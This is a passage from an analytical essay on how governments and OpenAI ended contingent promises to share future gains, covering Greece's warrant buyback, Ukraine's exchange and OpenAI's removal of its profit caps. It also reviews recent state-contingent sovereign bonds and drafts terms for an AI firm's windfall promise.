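The drawback is that the public would have to sell part of its claim, and buyers pay little for distant and uncertain payments. But a small sale would be enough. If the distributor sold a tenth of its claim, the investors would be owed about $21 billion of a $209 billion payment, enough to justify hiring good lawyers. The contract would have to apply any ruling to every holder, as happened in London, and let a small group sue alone. Under a rule like the one in New York, investors with a tenth of the claim could not sue unless the distributor joined them, so the firm would need to win over only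 the distributor.

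## Ending the promise early: buybacks and exchanges

In 2025 Greece, Ukraine and OpenAI each ended a promise to share future gains before making a large payment on it. Greece exercised a right it had kept in the contract, and Ukraine had to persuade its investors. OpenAI needed the agreement of its own nonprofit's board and, in practice, of two state attorneys general.

### Greece's right to buy

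Greece's 2012 warrants included a call option, in a clause that Bright quotes in full. At any time after 1 January 2020, Greece could buy some or all of the warrants with 30 to 60 days' notice, and every holder then had to sell. Greece did not have to give a reason or hold a vote.

For years Greece had little reason to use the option, because its economy was too small for the warrants to pay. That was changing by 2025. According to Filenews' *Greece* (2025), growth had passed the 2 percent threshold every year from 2021 to 2024, and GDP in current prices had reached €237 billion. The article forecast that GDP would pass the other threshold, about €266 billion, within two years, and that the warrants would then cost Greece €500 million to €600 million a year until 2042.

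Greece would have owed that much only at the start. The warrants' notional had been shrinking since 2023, in step with the bonds that Greece issued with them. If Greece had met both tests every year from 2026, it would have paid about €505 million in 2027, and the payment would then have fallen by about €30 million a year. The total by 2042 would have been about €4.3 billion.

On 4 April 2025 Greece gave notice that it would buy all the warrants for €252.28 per 1,000. It paid on 14 May.

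### A quarter of a cent

Greece's buyback price for its debt warrants was just over a quarter of a cent on the euro. Reuters reported it as just over 25 cents, a hundred times too high, in *Greek warrant holders form creditor group amid government buyback* (Strohecker, 2025) and again a year later in *Greece wins UK ruling on debt warrants buyback over creditor opposition* (2026).

The mistake comes from misreading the unit. The price in the judgment is for 1,000 warrants, each with a face value of €100, according to Cbonds' *Greece Bonds, GGB 0% 15oct2042, EUR*. So €252.28 is the price for €100,000 of notional, which is about 0.25 percent, or a quarter of a cent per euro. The Baltic bank Luminor, which passed the payment on to its customers, also got this wrong. It first announced a rate of €25.228 and corrected it to €0.25228 per €100 of notional one day before the payment (Luminor 2025).

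| Price per euro of notional | Cost of buying all €62.4 billion |
|---|---|
| 25 cents (press reports) | €15.7 billion |
| 0.25 cents (the judgment) | €157 million |

Filenews put the cost at about €160 million, which fits only the lower price. Paying 25 cents would have made no sense anyway, because the warrants could have paid at most 18 cents per euro of notional, even if the notional had never shrunk. The Greek Ministry of Finance (2012) limited payments to 1 percent of the notional a year, and only 18 annual payments were left.

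### The price formula in court

The contract set the price of 1,000 warrants as follows:

> Price = average of (last bid + last ask) ÷ 2 over the 30 trading days before the notice

A bid is the price a dealer offers to pay, and an ask is the price at which the dealer offers to sell. Greece took both from HDAT, the Bank of Greece's electronic market. Investors had not been able to trade the warrants on HDAT since August 2019, although they could still trade them elsewhere. Two Greek banks, National Bank of Greece and Piraeus Bank, had kept posting quotes on HDAT. If it had no quotes for a given day, the finance ministry had to get them from three to five large European banks.

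According to Strohecker, investors with more than 40 percent of the warrants formed a group and hired the law firm White & Case. They argued that a "trading day" meant a day on which HDAT was open for trading in these particular warrants. There had been no such day since 2019, so they said Greece should have asked the European banks. They also argued that the warrants traded elsewhere at much higher prices.

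Rather than wait for them to sue, Greece asked the High Court in London to declare the purchase valid, and on 6 May 2026 Bright ruled in its favour on all the main issues. He found that HDAT had been open on the 30 days and that the two banks had been willing to trade at the prices they posted. He also held that it made no difference whether those prices matched the market, because the contract defined "Market Price" by a formula, and investors who bought the warrants had accepted the formula, good or bad.

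English judges had taken the same approach to Argentina's warrants, where it cost the government €1.33 billion. In both cases they enforced the contract as written and did not judge its economic merits.

The evidence on the actual market price favours Greece but is thin. The only expert, the bond trader Peter Charles, testified that the confirmed trades in those weeks all took place between the HDAT bid and ask, some above the price Greece paid and some below it. He was not cross-examined, because nobody opposed Greece at the trial. The two banks are also primary dealers, so they trade Greek government debt continuously under rules set by the Bank of Greece. Bright found no bad faith, but investors had some reason to want quotes from banks with less Greek business at stake.

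#### An empty chair

Under the contract, almost nobody except the trustee, Wilmington Trust, could sue Greece on the holders' behalf. Wilmington filed a defence with €1.25 million in funding from Greece, but stopped taking part when Greece ended the funding.

The court had offered holders the chance to join the case, but none did. Instead, the group sent a long letter through White & Case. The group's 40 percent stake entitled it to only about €63 million at the price Greece paid, so doubling that price would have earned its members another €63 million. English courts usually make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, which may have put them off. They could have tried to appeal, but there is no public sign that they did.

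A windfall promise could easily fail in the same way. If the distributor depends on the firm for its legal budget, the firm can decide how long the distributor keeps fighting. The contract should require the firm to set aside money for any dispute in advance, where it can't take it back.

### Why the price was so low

Greece paid €157 million for the warrants. In May 2025 they would have been worth between €500 million and €700 million, even if growth missed the 2 percent threshold in half of the years to 2042 and an investor discounted the payments at a steep 20 percent a year. The lower value assumes that GDP would pass its separate threshold in 2027, and the higher value assumes 2026. Proto Thema's *Greece goes to UK courts over 2012 warrants with a growth clause* puts the country's gain at €219 million without explaining the figure. If it is the value of the warrants minus the price,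 the government paid about 42 percent of what it thought they were worth.

One likely reason for the low price is the call option itself. An investor who buys a warrant in 2024 hopes for payments that start in 2027. But the government can also foresee the first payment, and it can force her to sell before then at the market price. If she expects that, she cares only about what the next investor will pay, and that investor has the same problem. The price can therefore stay near zero even when large payments are likely, and the government then buys at that price.

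Some value remains because a government may be slow, short of cash or worried about its reputation. Holders also can't count on the announcement to raise the buyback price, because the average covers only the days before the notice.

When Bulgaria used its call option in similar circumstances, it had to repay the bonds, so holders lost the extra payments but got their principal back. A Greek warrant had no principal, so the call option ended the holder's entire claim.

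Most windfall promises have no principal either. Giving a firm the right to buy out its promise at "fair market value" would be like including the Greek clause, with the added problem that nobody trades the claim. The firm would have the most influence over the price, and it would probably buy just as the windfall began to look likely.

### Ukraine's second attempt

Ukraine's talks with a group of warrant holders failed in April 2025, and on 2 June the government missed the payment for 2023. A new offer in December succeeded. It needed approval from holders of 75 percent of the warrants, which would bind the rest.

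Holders of 99.06 percent agreed. They gave up warrants with a notional of $2.64 billion for $3.50 billion of ordinary notes due in 2032 and another $34 million of notes due in 2030 and 2034, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Finance. The government then cancelled all the warrants. (White & Case, the firm that represented Greece's unhappy investors, advised Ukraine's finance ministry.)

Each dollar of notional therefore became $1.34 of notes, more than 500 times what Greek holders received per unit of notional. The Greek warrants had a low ceiling and had never paid anything, whereas Ukraine's had no ceiling from 2024 onwards and Ukraine had already missed a payment on them. It owed outside holders about $541 million of that payment, or 20 cents per dollar of notional. Subtracting this leaves about $1.13 in notes for all future years.

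The exchange rule matters because without it a few investors can spoil a deal that suits everyone else. If 90 percent of holders accept a cut, the other 10 percent can refuse it and sue for full payment from a debtor that can now afford it. Argentina spent a decade in court with such creditors after 2005. A rule that lets a large majority bind the minority removes the reward for holding out. It also makes accepting safer, since holders don't have to worry that others will get a better deal. That may explain part of the 99 percent, so the figure doesn't show that nearly everyone thought the price was generous.

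#### Who gained

The finance ministry estimated that the warrants could have cost $6 billion to $20 billion. That estimate isn't directly comparable with $3.5 billion of notes, because the warrant payments would have been spread over 17 years and most of the notes fall due in 2032.

Discounting the warrant payments that Ukraine avoided makes the saving smaller. As a rough estimate, if Ukraine had made the payments in 17 equal yearly instalments, then at a 10 percent discount rate the exchange saves money only if they would have totalled more than about $7.5 billion before discounting. At 15 percent, the threshold is about $9.9 billion. Both calculations count the new notes at face value, which probably overstates their cost to Ukraine. The exchange was therefore a good deal across most of the ministry's range, but a bad one near the bottom.

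Ukraine also gave up its protection against slow growth. The warrants would have cost nothing beyond the missed payment if growth stayed at 3 percent or below after the war. Now the government owes $3.5 billion, with interest, whatever the economy does. A finance ministry that expects to rebuild a country may reasonably prefer a fixed debt, because it is easier to plan around and other creditors can see what the government owes. The ministry says that the deal supports the debt targets in its IMF programme and fits the expectations of the Group of Creditors of Ukraine, the governments that have lent to it. Those governments did not want private investors to collect a share of the recovery they were helping to pay for.

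The holders did well too. In 2015 Ukraine's creditors gave up one dollar of principal for each dollar of warrant notional. For each dollar given up, a creditor who kept the warrants until the end received about 3 cents in cash and then $1.34 in notes. If Ukraine repays the notes, the creditor will have recovered the whole 2015 loss plus about 3 percent a year, so the haircut will in effect have been a long, low-interest loan.

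Both sides can gain from such a trade because investors demand a large premium for holding GDP warrants. That premium lowers a warrant's price, which makes it a poor bargain for a government to issue but lets the government buy it back for less than it is likely to pay out.

A firm that promised to share a windfall would have the same opportunity on a larger scale. In the earlier example, the firm expected its promise to cost nearly $1.1 billion, but the public valued it at $17 million. An offer of $50 million to cancel the promise would look generous to the public, though it would be under 5 percent of the cost the firm expected.

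### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for those who came later. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

This was a windfall promise with a very high trigger and a 100 percent rate above it, much like the one Bostrom sketched in 2014. In its early years it looked like a formality, because a hundredfold return on a research laboratory seemed very unlikely.

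On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company and a warrant for more shares. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

#### What the nonprofit gave up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the change potentially the largest theft in human history. He argued that the nonprofit had owned most of the value in futures where OpenAI became enormously valuable, and had exchanged this for a minority stake. He estimated that the change transferred hundreds of billions of dollars to investors.

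The company's main argument is that the nonprofit will get money sooner. Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms it would have waited until investors had received all that the caps allowed, which could have taken decades. It can now sell shares and spend the proceeds, starting with its $25 billion commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued in May 2025 that the caps made sense when it seemed one company might dominate the field, but not in a market with many strong competitors. The caps also put off investors. SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its 2025 investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

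Whether the nonprofit lost depends heavily on how fast the caps would have risen. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years and multiply them by more than fifteen by 2040.

The table shows what the nonprofit's claim would be worth in 2040 at different company values. It assumes, for illustration, that the caps totaled $500 billion in 2025. The last column leaves out the Foundation's warrant and assumes the company issues no more shares.

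| Value of the company in 2040 | Old claim, if the caps stayed fixed | Old claim, if the caps rose 20% a year | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | Nothing | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.5 trillion | $12.3 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The nonprofit would have been better off under the old terms if the company were worth more than about $680 billion with fixed caps, or more than $10 trillion with rising caps.

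The option formula from the valuation of the Foundation's warrant gives a rough value for the old claim in 2025. With the company worth $500 billion and a volatility of 40 percent, the claim was worth about $340 billion if the caps were fixed and about $70 billion if they were rising. The Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, plus rights that it later valued at $26.8 billion. At this volatility, Mowshowitz is right by a wide margin if the caps would have stayed fixed, but the nonprofit received more than it gave up if they would have kept rising. At a volatility of 60 percent, the old claim was worth about $410 billion with fixed caps and $220 billion with rising ones, so the nonprofit received less than it gave up in both cases.

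These figures somewhat overstate what the old claim was worth. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion expecting the caps to be removed, and they might have paid much less for a company that kept them. The promise also seems to have been weakening for some time before it ended, since the caps had been rising. The nonprofit controlled the company and could agree to new terms without asking anyone outside.

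I would put more weight on this last point than on any estimate of the loss.

### Who had to agree

At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board accepted the new terms on behalf of the public. When the deal closed, the boards of the nonprofit and the company had almost the same members, and Taylor chaired both. So the people who decided what the nonprofit should get for its claim were also responsible for the company that would benefit from ending that claim. Microsoft, by contrast, had its own lawyers in the negotiations and received shares, long-lasting rights to OpenAI's technology and a large cloud contract.

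The public's only independent representatives were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. As overseers of charities, either could have gone to court to block the deal. Taylor wrote that OpenAI talked to them for nearly a year and made several changes as a result. The most important was to keep the nonprofit in charge, which OpenAI announced in May 2025. Its December 2024 plan would have let the company run itself, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. OpenAI also agreed that on questions of safety and security the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Neither attorney general objected to the final version.

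An attorney general can stop a charity from giving its assets away, but she is poorly placed to negotiate their price. Threatening to sue is a crude way to settle whether a stake should be 26 or 40 percent, and she loses nothing herself if the price is too low.

A deal approved by a vote can still bind people who never accepted it. Bright reasoned that Greece's investors had accepted the call option when they bought the warrants, but some of the original holders had never chosen them. In 2012 Greece passed a law that let bondholders vote to exchange all of its older bonds issued under Greek law, worth about €177 billion. According to the Greek Ministry of Finance, the exchange would bind everyone if holders of half of the bonds by value voted and holders of two-thirds of that amount approved. Holders of €59 billion, one-third of the total, could in principle impose the exchange, including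 the warrants, on everyone else. This weakens Bright's argument only a little, because by 2025 most of the warrants had probably passed to investors who bought them knowingly.

| | Greece | Ukraine | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ended | GDP warrants due to run until 2042 | GDP warrants with payments until 2041 | The nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps |
| Whose consent the promisor needed | Nobody's | Holders of 75% of the warrants | The nonprofit's board, investors and, in effect, two attorneys general |
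| What the beneficiaries received | 0.25 cents in cash per euro of notional | $1.34 in notes per dollar of notional | 26% of the company and a warrant |
| Did the beneficiaries vote? | No | Yes | No |

Ukraine's warrant holders, who could vote on the exchange, got by far the best price. The vote may not explain all of the difference, because Ukraine's warrants were also worth more. But Greece's investors would have been in a much stronger position under Ukraine's rule, because their group held more than 40 percent of the warrants, enough to block an exchange that needs 75 percent approval.

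### Consent when the beneficiary is everyone

Eight billion people can't vote on a buyout, so someone has to act for them. Under the Windfall Clause this would be the distributor, so a firm that wanted to end its promise would only have to persuade one organisation. The distributor's managers might be tempted by a modest sum that they could spend now, since the people who would have benefited from a windfall decades later could not complain. Other promises are even easier to end. For example, Anthropic could change its plans for the Public Benefit Fund without any outsider's consent.

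A contract could make the distributor's consent harder to win by requiring a court or an attorney general to approve any release, and by requiring a valuation from someone neither side chose alone. That would have helped OpenAI's nonprofit, although the valuer would still have had to guess the volatility, which can change the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

A top-up rule would be a better protection because it would not depend on a forecast. People who sell a private company sometimes insist on an extra payment if the buyer soon resells it for much more, and a windfall promise could work the same way. Suppose a firm pays $5 billion to cancel its obligations under the Windfall Clause and, eight years later, earns $2 trillion in a world economy of $100 trillion. Under a ten-year top-up rule, it would still owe the $209 billion for that year, less the $5 billion it had already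 paid.

The firm would then gain little by buying out its promise just before a windfall. It would also offer less for a buyout because it would get less protection in return, so a distributor that needed money early would receive less. Ten years may also be too short, because a firm that expected a windfall in the eleventh year could still buy out its promise cheaply, as Greece did about two years before its first payment might have fallen due.

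## How issues since 2024 were redesigned

While Greece and Ukraine were getting out of their old warrants, several governments, including Ukraine's, offered creditors a newer kind of contingent claim. Suriname offered one in late 2023, Sri Lanka, Zambia and Ukraine issued theirs in 2024, and Ethiopia agreed to one in January 2026 but then dropped it. All of them cap what the government can owe, and most depend on only one or a few tests of the economy.

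### Sri Lanka's single test

Sri Lanka suspended payments on its foreign debt in April 2022 and exchanged its old bonds for new ones in December 2024. The new ones include four "macro-linked bonds" due between 2030 and 2038. Their principal totals about $6.2 billion, according to the Government of Sri Lanka's *Settlement of Consent Solicitation and Invitation to Exchange* (2024). They pay interest and repay principal like ordinary bonds, but their terms change once, in 2028, depending on how the economy performed from 2025 to 2027.

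The main test is average GDP in dollars over those three years, which the IMF had forecast at $88.6 billion. The government owes more principal and interest if the average passes $94 billion and real growth from 2024 to 2027 adds up to more than 11.5 percent. It owes less principal if the average is $86.7 billion or less. Deccan Herald's *Sri Lanka's ambitious governance and macro-linked bonds* explains that the government wanted the growth condition so that it would not pay more when GDP in dollars rose only because the rupee got stronger.

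De Mel, Rajakulendran and Wickramaarachchi (2025) calculated Sri Lanka's debt relief from the whole exchange in each case, measured as the reduction in present value. Their report, *Debt Update*, is from the Colombo think-tank Verité Research.

| Average GDP, 2025–27 | Real growth, 2024–27 | Debt relief |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $84.7 billion | Below 11.5% | 45.4% |
| $84.7 to $86.7 billion | Below 11.5% | 41.1% |
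| $86.7 to $94 billion | Any | 39.7% |
| $94 to $99 billion | Above 11.5% | 35.7% |
| $99 to $107 billion | Above 11.5% | 33.5% |
| Above $107 billion | Above 11.5% | 32.9% |

The first step up, when GDP passes $94 billion, costs Sri Lanka 4 points of relief, or about $550 million in present value, while going on to the top bracket costs only about $390 million more. The rule therefore has a jump like the one in Argentina's warrants, but the extra payments cannot exceed about $250 million a year.

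Sri Lanka will probably pass the GDP test. Its economy was already running at $94 billion in early 2024, and de Mel and colleagues expected in July 2025 that it would reach the top bracket. The growth test could be closer. The economy grew 5.0 percent in 2025, and the IMF (2026) projected 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027, which compounds to 11.6 percent. The break-even growth rates that de Mel and colleagues give make sense only if growth during 2024, also about 5 percent, counts too. In that case the total is about 17 percent and Sri Lanka passes easily. If the count starts from the 2024 level, it passes by 0.1 percentage points. Up to $940 million depends on the result. Argentina's €1.33 billion lawsuit was also about which year a clause meant.

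The government seems resigned to paying something. Early in 2026 the Treasury secretary said Sri Lanka would meet the IMF's debt targets even if it passed the first threshold, according to Daily FT's *ISB yields ease despite Ditwah, signalling solid market confidence in Sri Lanka*. The Treasury's *Details of Outstanding International Sovereign Bonds* (2026) lists all four bonds as still outstanding on 31 July 2026.

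Sri Lanka also issued a "governance-linked" bond, whose interest rate falls by up to 0.75 percentage points if the government meets targets for tax revenue and publishes its fiscal plans. Verité Research, which designed the bond, estimates that the government could save $70 million.

### Zambia's Bond B

Zambia's 2024 exchange produced a bond with a very low interest rate that matures in 2053. Its terms include an "upside case", in which it turns into an expensive bond that matures in 2035. Zambia Is Back's *Zambia’s Bond Buyback Not Distressed Debt Exchange*, a reprint of a note by the rating agency Fitch, gives two ways this could happen:

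- The IMF rates Zambia's capacity to carry debt as "medium" instead of "weak" for two half-yearly periods in a row between January 2026 and December 2028.
- Zambia's exports and its government revenue, both measured in dollars, beat the IMF's December 2023 forecasts on a three-year average.

The rating depends on a score that combines the country's growth, reserves and remittances with world growth and a World Bank assessment of the country's policies. Zambia needed 2.69 for an upgrade. In August 2025 its score slipped from 2.62 to 2.58, and the bond's price fell, according to Zawya's *Zambia's dollar bonds drop over debt indicator worries*. By February 2026 the score had risen to 2.60, and Culverhouse (2026), in *Zambia*, still expected an upgrade that year.

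Kalenga (2026), in *The Upside Case and the Growth Penalty*, estimated that the upgrade would have raised yearly interest on Bond B from less than $7 million to more than $100 million. It would also have raised the present value of Zambia's repayments by about half, to $2.8 billion, and cut the country's debt relief from about 44 percent to about 15 percent. In Sri Lanka's worst case, by comparison, relief falls by about 7 percentage points.

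In June 2026, before the outcome was known, Zambia bought back almost 98 percent of Bond B with the help of a $600 million financing. Kalenga considers the buyback decisive evidence that the clause penalised growth. It shows at least that Zambia's finance ministry, like those of Greece and Ukraine, thought the risk was worth paying to remove.

### Ukraine's second contingent promise

Ukraine restructured most of its bonds in August 2024 but left out its GDP warrants because they were too complicated. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of USD 20.5 Billion Sovereign and Sovereign-Guaranteed Eurobonds*, investors exchanged the $20.5 billion of bonds for new ones with $15.2 billion of principal. Investors can recover some of the lost principal through two of the new series, due in 2035 and 2036.

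White & Case's *Ukraine concludes historic restructuring of US$20.5 billion of international bonds* gives the date for any increase as 1 February 2030. The increase depends only on GDP in 2028, measured against the IMF's June 2024 forecast. The July 2024 terms, which Rolfs Venezuela-Blog (2024) reposted, require nominal GDP to be at least 3 percent above that forecast. Real GDP must at least match the forecast, which had the economy growing 4.3 percent in 2028, as Interfax (2024) reported.

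Comparing the size of Ukraine's economy with the IMF's forecast fixes the worst fault of the 2015 warrants, which paid out for any fast growth, even a rebound from a collapse. If the war-damaged economy grows 10 percent in 2028 but is still smaller than the IMF expected, Ukraine will owe nothing extra. The drawback is that the test depends on a single year. Ukraine could be above the forecast in 2028 and far below it in 2031, and it would still owe the additional principal.

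After Ukraine exchanged its GDP warrants in December 2025, holders of its 2024 bonds also asked for better terms, according to UNN's *Ukrainian bondholders seek improved terms after GDP warrant exchange*.

### Suriname's oil and Ethiopia's exports

Suriname's instrument has the simplest measure: royalties from Block 58, an offshore oil field from which the country expects large revenues. Under the terms in OE Digital's *Suriname Proposes Exchange of $675M Bonds for Oil-linked Debt* (2023), the government keeps the first $100 million in royalties, and holders then get 30 percent of the yearly royalties until 2050.

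The government can never owe more than it has just received, and nobody has to estimate GDP or agree on an exchange rate. The bondholders' committee said Suriname would keep "a significant majority" of the oil proceeds, according to NCB Capital Markets' *Suriname Launches Terms of $675 Million Debt Restructuring*. This is probably true because the government also expects profit oil, income taxes and dividends from the field.

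Royalties can't begin until oil production starts, which Mayer Brown (2025) expected by mid-2028. Suriname is already preparing to buy back some or all of the oil-linked notes, along with older bonds. In late 2025 it sold $1.575 billion of new bonds and put part of the money in an overseas account for these buybacks, according to the IMF's *Suriname* (2025).

Ethiopia defaulted on its only international bond, worth $1 billion, in December 2023. Talks with the bondholders once broke down over the details of a contingent instrument, according to GlobalCapital's *Ethiopia talks with bondholders collapse on details of VRI*. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to cut the principal by 15 percent and add an instrument linked to goods exports, which could pay up to $180 million by 2037 (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Bond Gains As Government Agrees On Debt Restructuring*). That deal collapsed when Ethiopia's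 government creditors objected, according to Semafor's *Ethiopia agrees $1B bond restructuring deal* (2026).

The preliminary deal that replaced it in June is not linked to exports. It cuts the principal by 12 percent and, according to Dawan Africa's *Ethiopia strikes preliminary $1 billion Eurobond restructuring deal*, includes a warrant that lets holders buy up to $1 billion of a future Ethiopian bond at market-based rates or, under certain conditions, take up to $90 million in cash. Compared with the earlier deal, bondholders gained $30 million in guaranteed principal, but their contingent claim is worth at most $90 million instead of $180 million.

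### What the new designs have in common

| | Trigger | When tested | Source of the figures | Most it can cost | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | GDP in dollars and real growth | Once, on 2025–27 | IMF | About $250 million extra a year | Outstanding |
| Zambia | IMF debt rating, or exports and revenue above forecast | Half-yearly, 2026–28 | IMF | 7.5% interest and repayment by 2035 | 98% bought back |
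| Ukraine | Nominal and real GDP against a forecast | Once, on 2028 | IMF forecast | A preset rise in principal | Outstanding |
| Suriname | Oil royalties above $100 million | Every year to 2050 | Royalties received | 30% of yearly royalties | Money set aside for a buyback |
| Ethiopia (January 2026) | Goods exports above forecast | Up to 2037 | IMF forecast | $180 million | Abandoned |

None of them had made a contingent payment by then.

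Sri Lanka, Zambia and Ukraine built the adjustment into ordinary bonds. *Sri Lanka’s Contractual Innovations*, an article in the Business Law Review, treats this change as one of the main advances. Investors can't sell the contingent part of a macro-linked bond separately, as many of Argentina's creditors did with their warrants. Holders also keep an ordinary claim to interest and principal if the economy does worse than expected, and a government that wants to end the contingent part has to buy back the whole bond.

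Fewer tests mean fewer occasions for a dispute, but each test matters more. Half a dozen Argentine payments each depended on a separate growth figure, while Sri Lanka's terms until 2038 all depend on one average.

Naming the IMF as the source settles in advance which of several published figures counts. It gives little protection against false statistics, since the IMF's data still come from governments.

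### Growth that costs too much

The harshest criticism of Sri Lanka's bonds came from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sri Lanka's Bond Deal Should Not Set a Precedent*, which examined a July 2024 draft. Under that draft, annual interest of $570 million could rise to $870 million in good times but fall only to $470 million in bad ones. A 10 percent rise in dollar GDP could increase bond payments by about 50 percent. Chandrasekhar's *Sri Lanka's Debt Restructuring*, also written in July 2024, called the agreement a win for private bondholders.

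Some of this is out of date. The July draft did not meet the debt limits of Sri Lanka's IMF programme, and the September deal raised the GDP thresholds and lowered some interest rates, as IFR reported. In the final version the debt relief can rise by 5.7 points or fall by 6.8, but a fall was always more likely, because the threshold for extra payments was the level of GDP that Sri Lanka had already reached in early 2024.

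The Council's other objection still applies. After 2028 the bonds have fixed terms, so they give Sri Lanka no help in a later crisis. The Sri Lankan Treasury's *Sri Lanka’s International Sovereign Bond Restructuring* replied that the growth test reduces the risk of paying more while capacity to pay is weak. The test cannot do this reliably, because it checks whether the economy grew, not why dollar GDP rose. Suppose GDP was $94 billion in 2024 and rupee GDP grows as the IMF reports and projects. Average GDP for 2025 to 2027 is then about $112 billion if the rupee holds steady against the dollar, $103 billion if it falls 4.2 percent a year, and just under $94 billion if it falls 9 percent a year. Real growth is the same in all three cases. If the rupee stayed strong until the end of 2027 and then dropped, Sri Lanka would be locked into payments based on a dollar income it no longer had.

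De Mel and colleagues argue that the country is better off in the top bracket even though it gets less relief. In that bracket, GDP is at least $18 billion a year above the IMF's original forecast. If the government collected only a tenth of that in tax, it would have $1.8 billion more revenue, about seven times the largest extra payment. They are right as long as the higher GDP lasts. The Council worries that it won't, and the contract has no second test to check whether it does.

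Zambia's Bond B is harder to defend. *Beyond Zambia's 2020 Sovereign Debt Default*, by the Zambian policy institute ZIPAR, points out that the bond gave creditors a share of a recovery without protecting the government against shocks. The Bretton Woods Committee's *State-Contingent Debt Instruments* (2024) notes that these instruments could also lower or delay payments when a debtor does worse than expected. Of the issues since 2023, only Sri Lanka's does this.

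#### Somebody else's forecast

Four of the five designs used an IMF forecast as a benchmark, and these forecasts can be badly wrong. According to the Finance for Development Lab's *Relief for Ethiopian debt relief?*, Ethiopia's goods exports were twice what the IMF had expected a year earlier, largely because of gold. Ethiopia's bondholders had argued that the forecast was too low, and waiting strengthened their bargaining position.

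A cautious forecast favours creditors, but it also lowers the amount that the IMF thinks a country can pay, so the country gets more relief at the start and may return some of it later. The forecast becomes a problem when it is so low that ordinary growth counts as a windfall.

#### Whether the complexity buys a faster deal

Defenders say contingent terms help the two sides settle sooner. Strohecker and George of Reuters quote one defender calling the instruments a "deal accelerator". Rothschild & Co's *Important Innovations in Sovereign Finance* (2024) also defends the Sri Lankan design, but Rothschild advised the bondholders.

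Negotiations over these instruments have had mixed results. Sri Lanka's restructuring took 983 days, the third-longest of 17 in a decade, and Zambia's was the longest. Ethiopia's talks broke down over the contingent part itself. Ukraine, whose terms were simpler, reached a deal after a week of closed meetings in July 2024. Governments may use these instruments mainly in difficult cases, so the instruments may not have caused the delays. The IMF wrote in 2025 that such clauses can speed up a restructuring but have costs and need careful tailoring. The investment bank Lazard, which advises governments, is more sceptical. Its *Towards More Complex and Costly Capital Structures* argues that the growing complexity of government debt is an improvement only if someone actively manages it.

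### A windfall promise on the new model

An AI firm could copy much of this redesign. The table shows a draft promise that uses the newer features and keeps the brackets of the 2020 Windfall Clause.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Form | The firm gives the distributor a $1 billion note that pays 5% a year until 2050 |
| Measure | The whole group's average yearly profit over three years, or its cash from operations before tax if that is lower, as a share of gross world product |
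| Test dates | 2033 and every third year after that |
| Payment | For the next three years, the amount the 2020 brackets give on the average, if that is more than the interest |
| Ceiling | $50 billion a year |
| Figures | Audited group accounts for profit, and the IMF for gross world product |
| Early exit | The firm may not buy the note back before the last test |

The note gives the distributor $50 million a year even if no windfall arrives. It also makes the promise harder to break, because a firm that refused a windfall payment would be defaulting on a bond, and many loan contracts let other lenders demand early repayment when that happens.

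Like Sri Lanka's growth test, using the lower of profit and cash keeps paper gains from counting as a windfall, and it avoids an all-or-nothing condition. The firm repeats the test every three years, so its payments fall again if its profits do.

Suppose the firm earns $1 trillion in 2030, $2 trillion in 2031 and $3 trillion in 2032, all in cash, while the world economy stays at $100 trillion. Average profit is $2 trillion, so the brackets require payments of $209 billion a year for 2033 to 2035. Profit then drops sharply and recovers. The table compares the $50 billion ceiling with one that limits each payment to 15 percent of that year's profit and carries any unpaid amount forward without interest.

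| Year | Profit | Due before any ceiling | Paid with the $50 billion ceiling | Paid with the 15% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $500 billion | $209 billion | $50 billion | $75 billion |
| 2034 | $2 trillion | $209 billion | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| 2035 | $3.5 trillion | $209 billion | $50 billion | $252 billion |
| Total | $6 trillion | $627 billion | $150 billion | $627 billion |

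The $50 billion ceiling costs the public more than three-quarters of what the brackets would otherwise give. If the firm earned $10 trillion a year, the brackets would give about $1.8 trillion, but the ceiling would limit the public to $50 billion, or half a percent of the profit. Sri Lanka has a better reason for a fixed ceiling than an AI firm would, because an unexpectedly large payment could push the country back into default.

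The 15 percent ceiling protects the firm in 2033 and still lets it pay everything it owes by 2035. But it also fails if profits stay above about $3.8 trillion a year, because the brackets then take more than 15 percent of profit and the backlog grows every year. A ceiling of half the year's profit would avoid this, since no bracket has a rate above 50 percent, but it would have given the firm no relief in 2033.

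Even without a ceiling, the distributor receives the money about three years after the firm earns it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, this delay makes the money worth about a quarter less. A yearly test would be faster but would bring back the problem of uneven profits that the average solves.

### Nobody publishes AI profits

The calculation requires the size of the world economy and a company's profits, and the IMF can supply only the first. Member countries must give the IMF their statistics, its staff examine them, and it can censure a government that falsifies them. No institution does this for company profits, and firms pay their own auditors.

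A tax authority comes closest, because it can demand documents and punish false returns. But its figures are usually confidential, and taxable profit can be much lower than the profit a firm reports to shareholders. The contract could require the firm to give its tax returns to an accountant the distributor appoints.

Sri Lanka's governance-linked bond offers a model for making the firm cooperate. The windfall payment could rise by a tenth in any year when the firm failed to publish full group accounts on time or refused the accountant access. In the example, the increase would cost the firm about $21 billion a year, far more than it could save by delaying its accounts but perhaps less than it could save by hiding a large part of its profit.

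## When a government makes the promise

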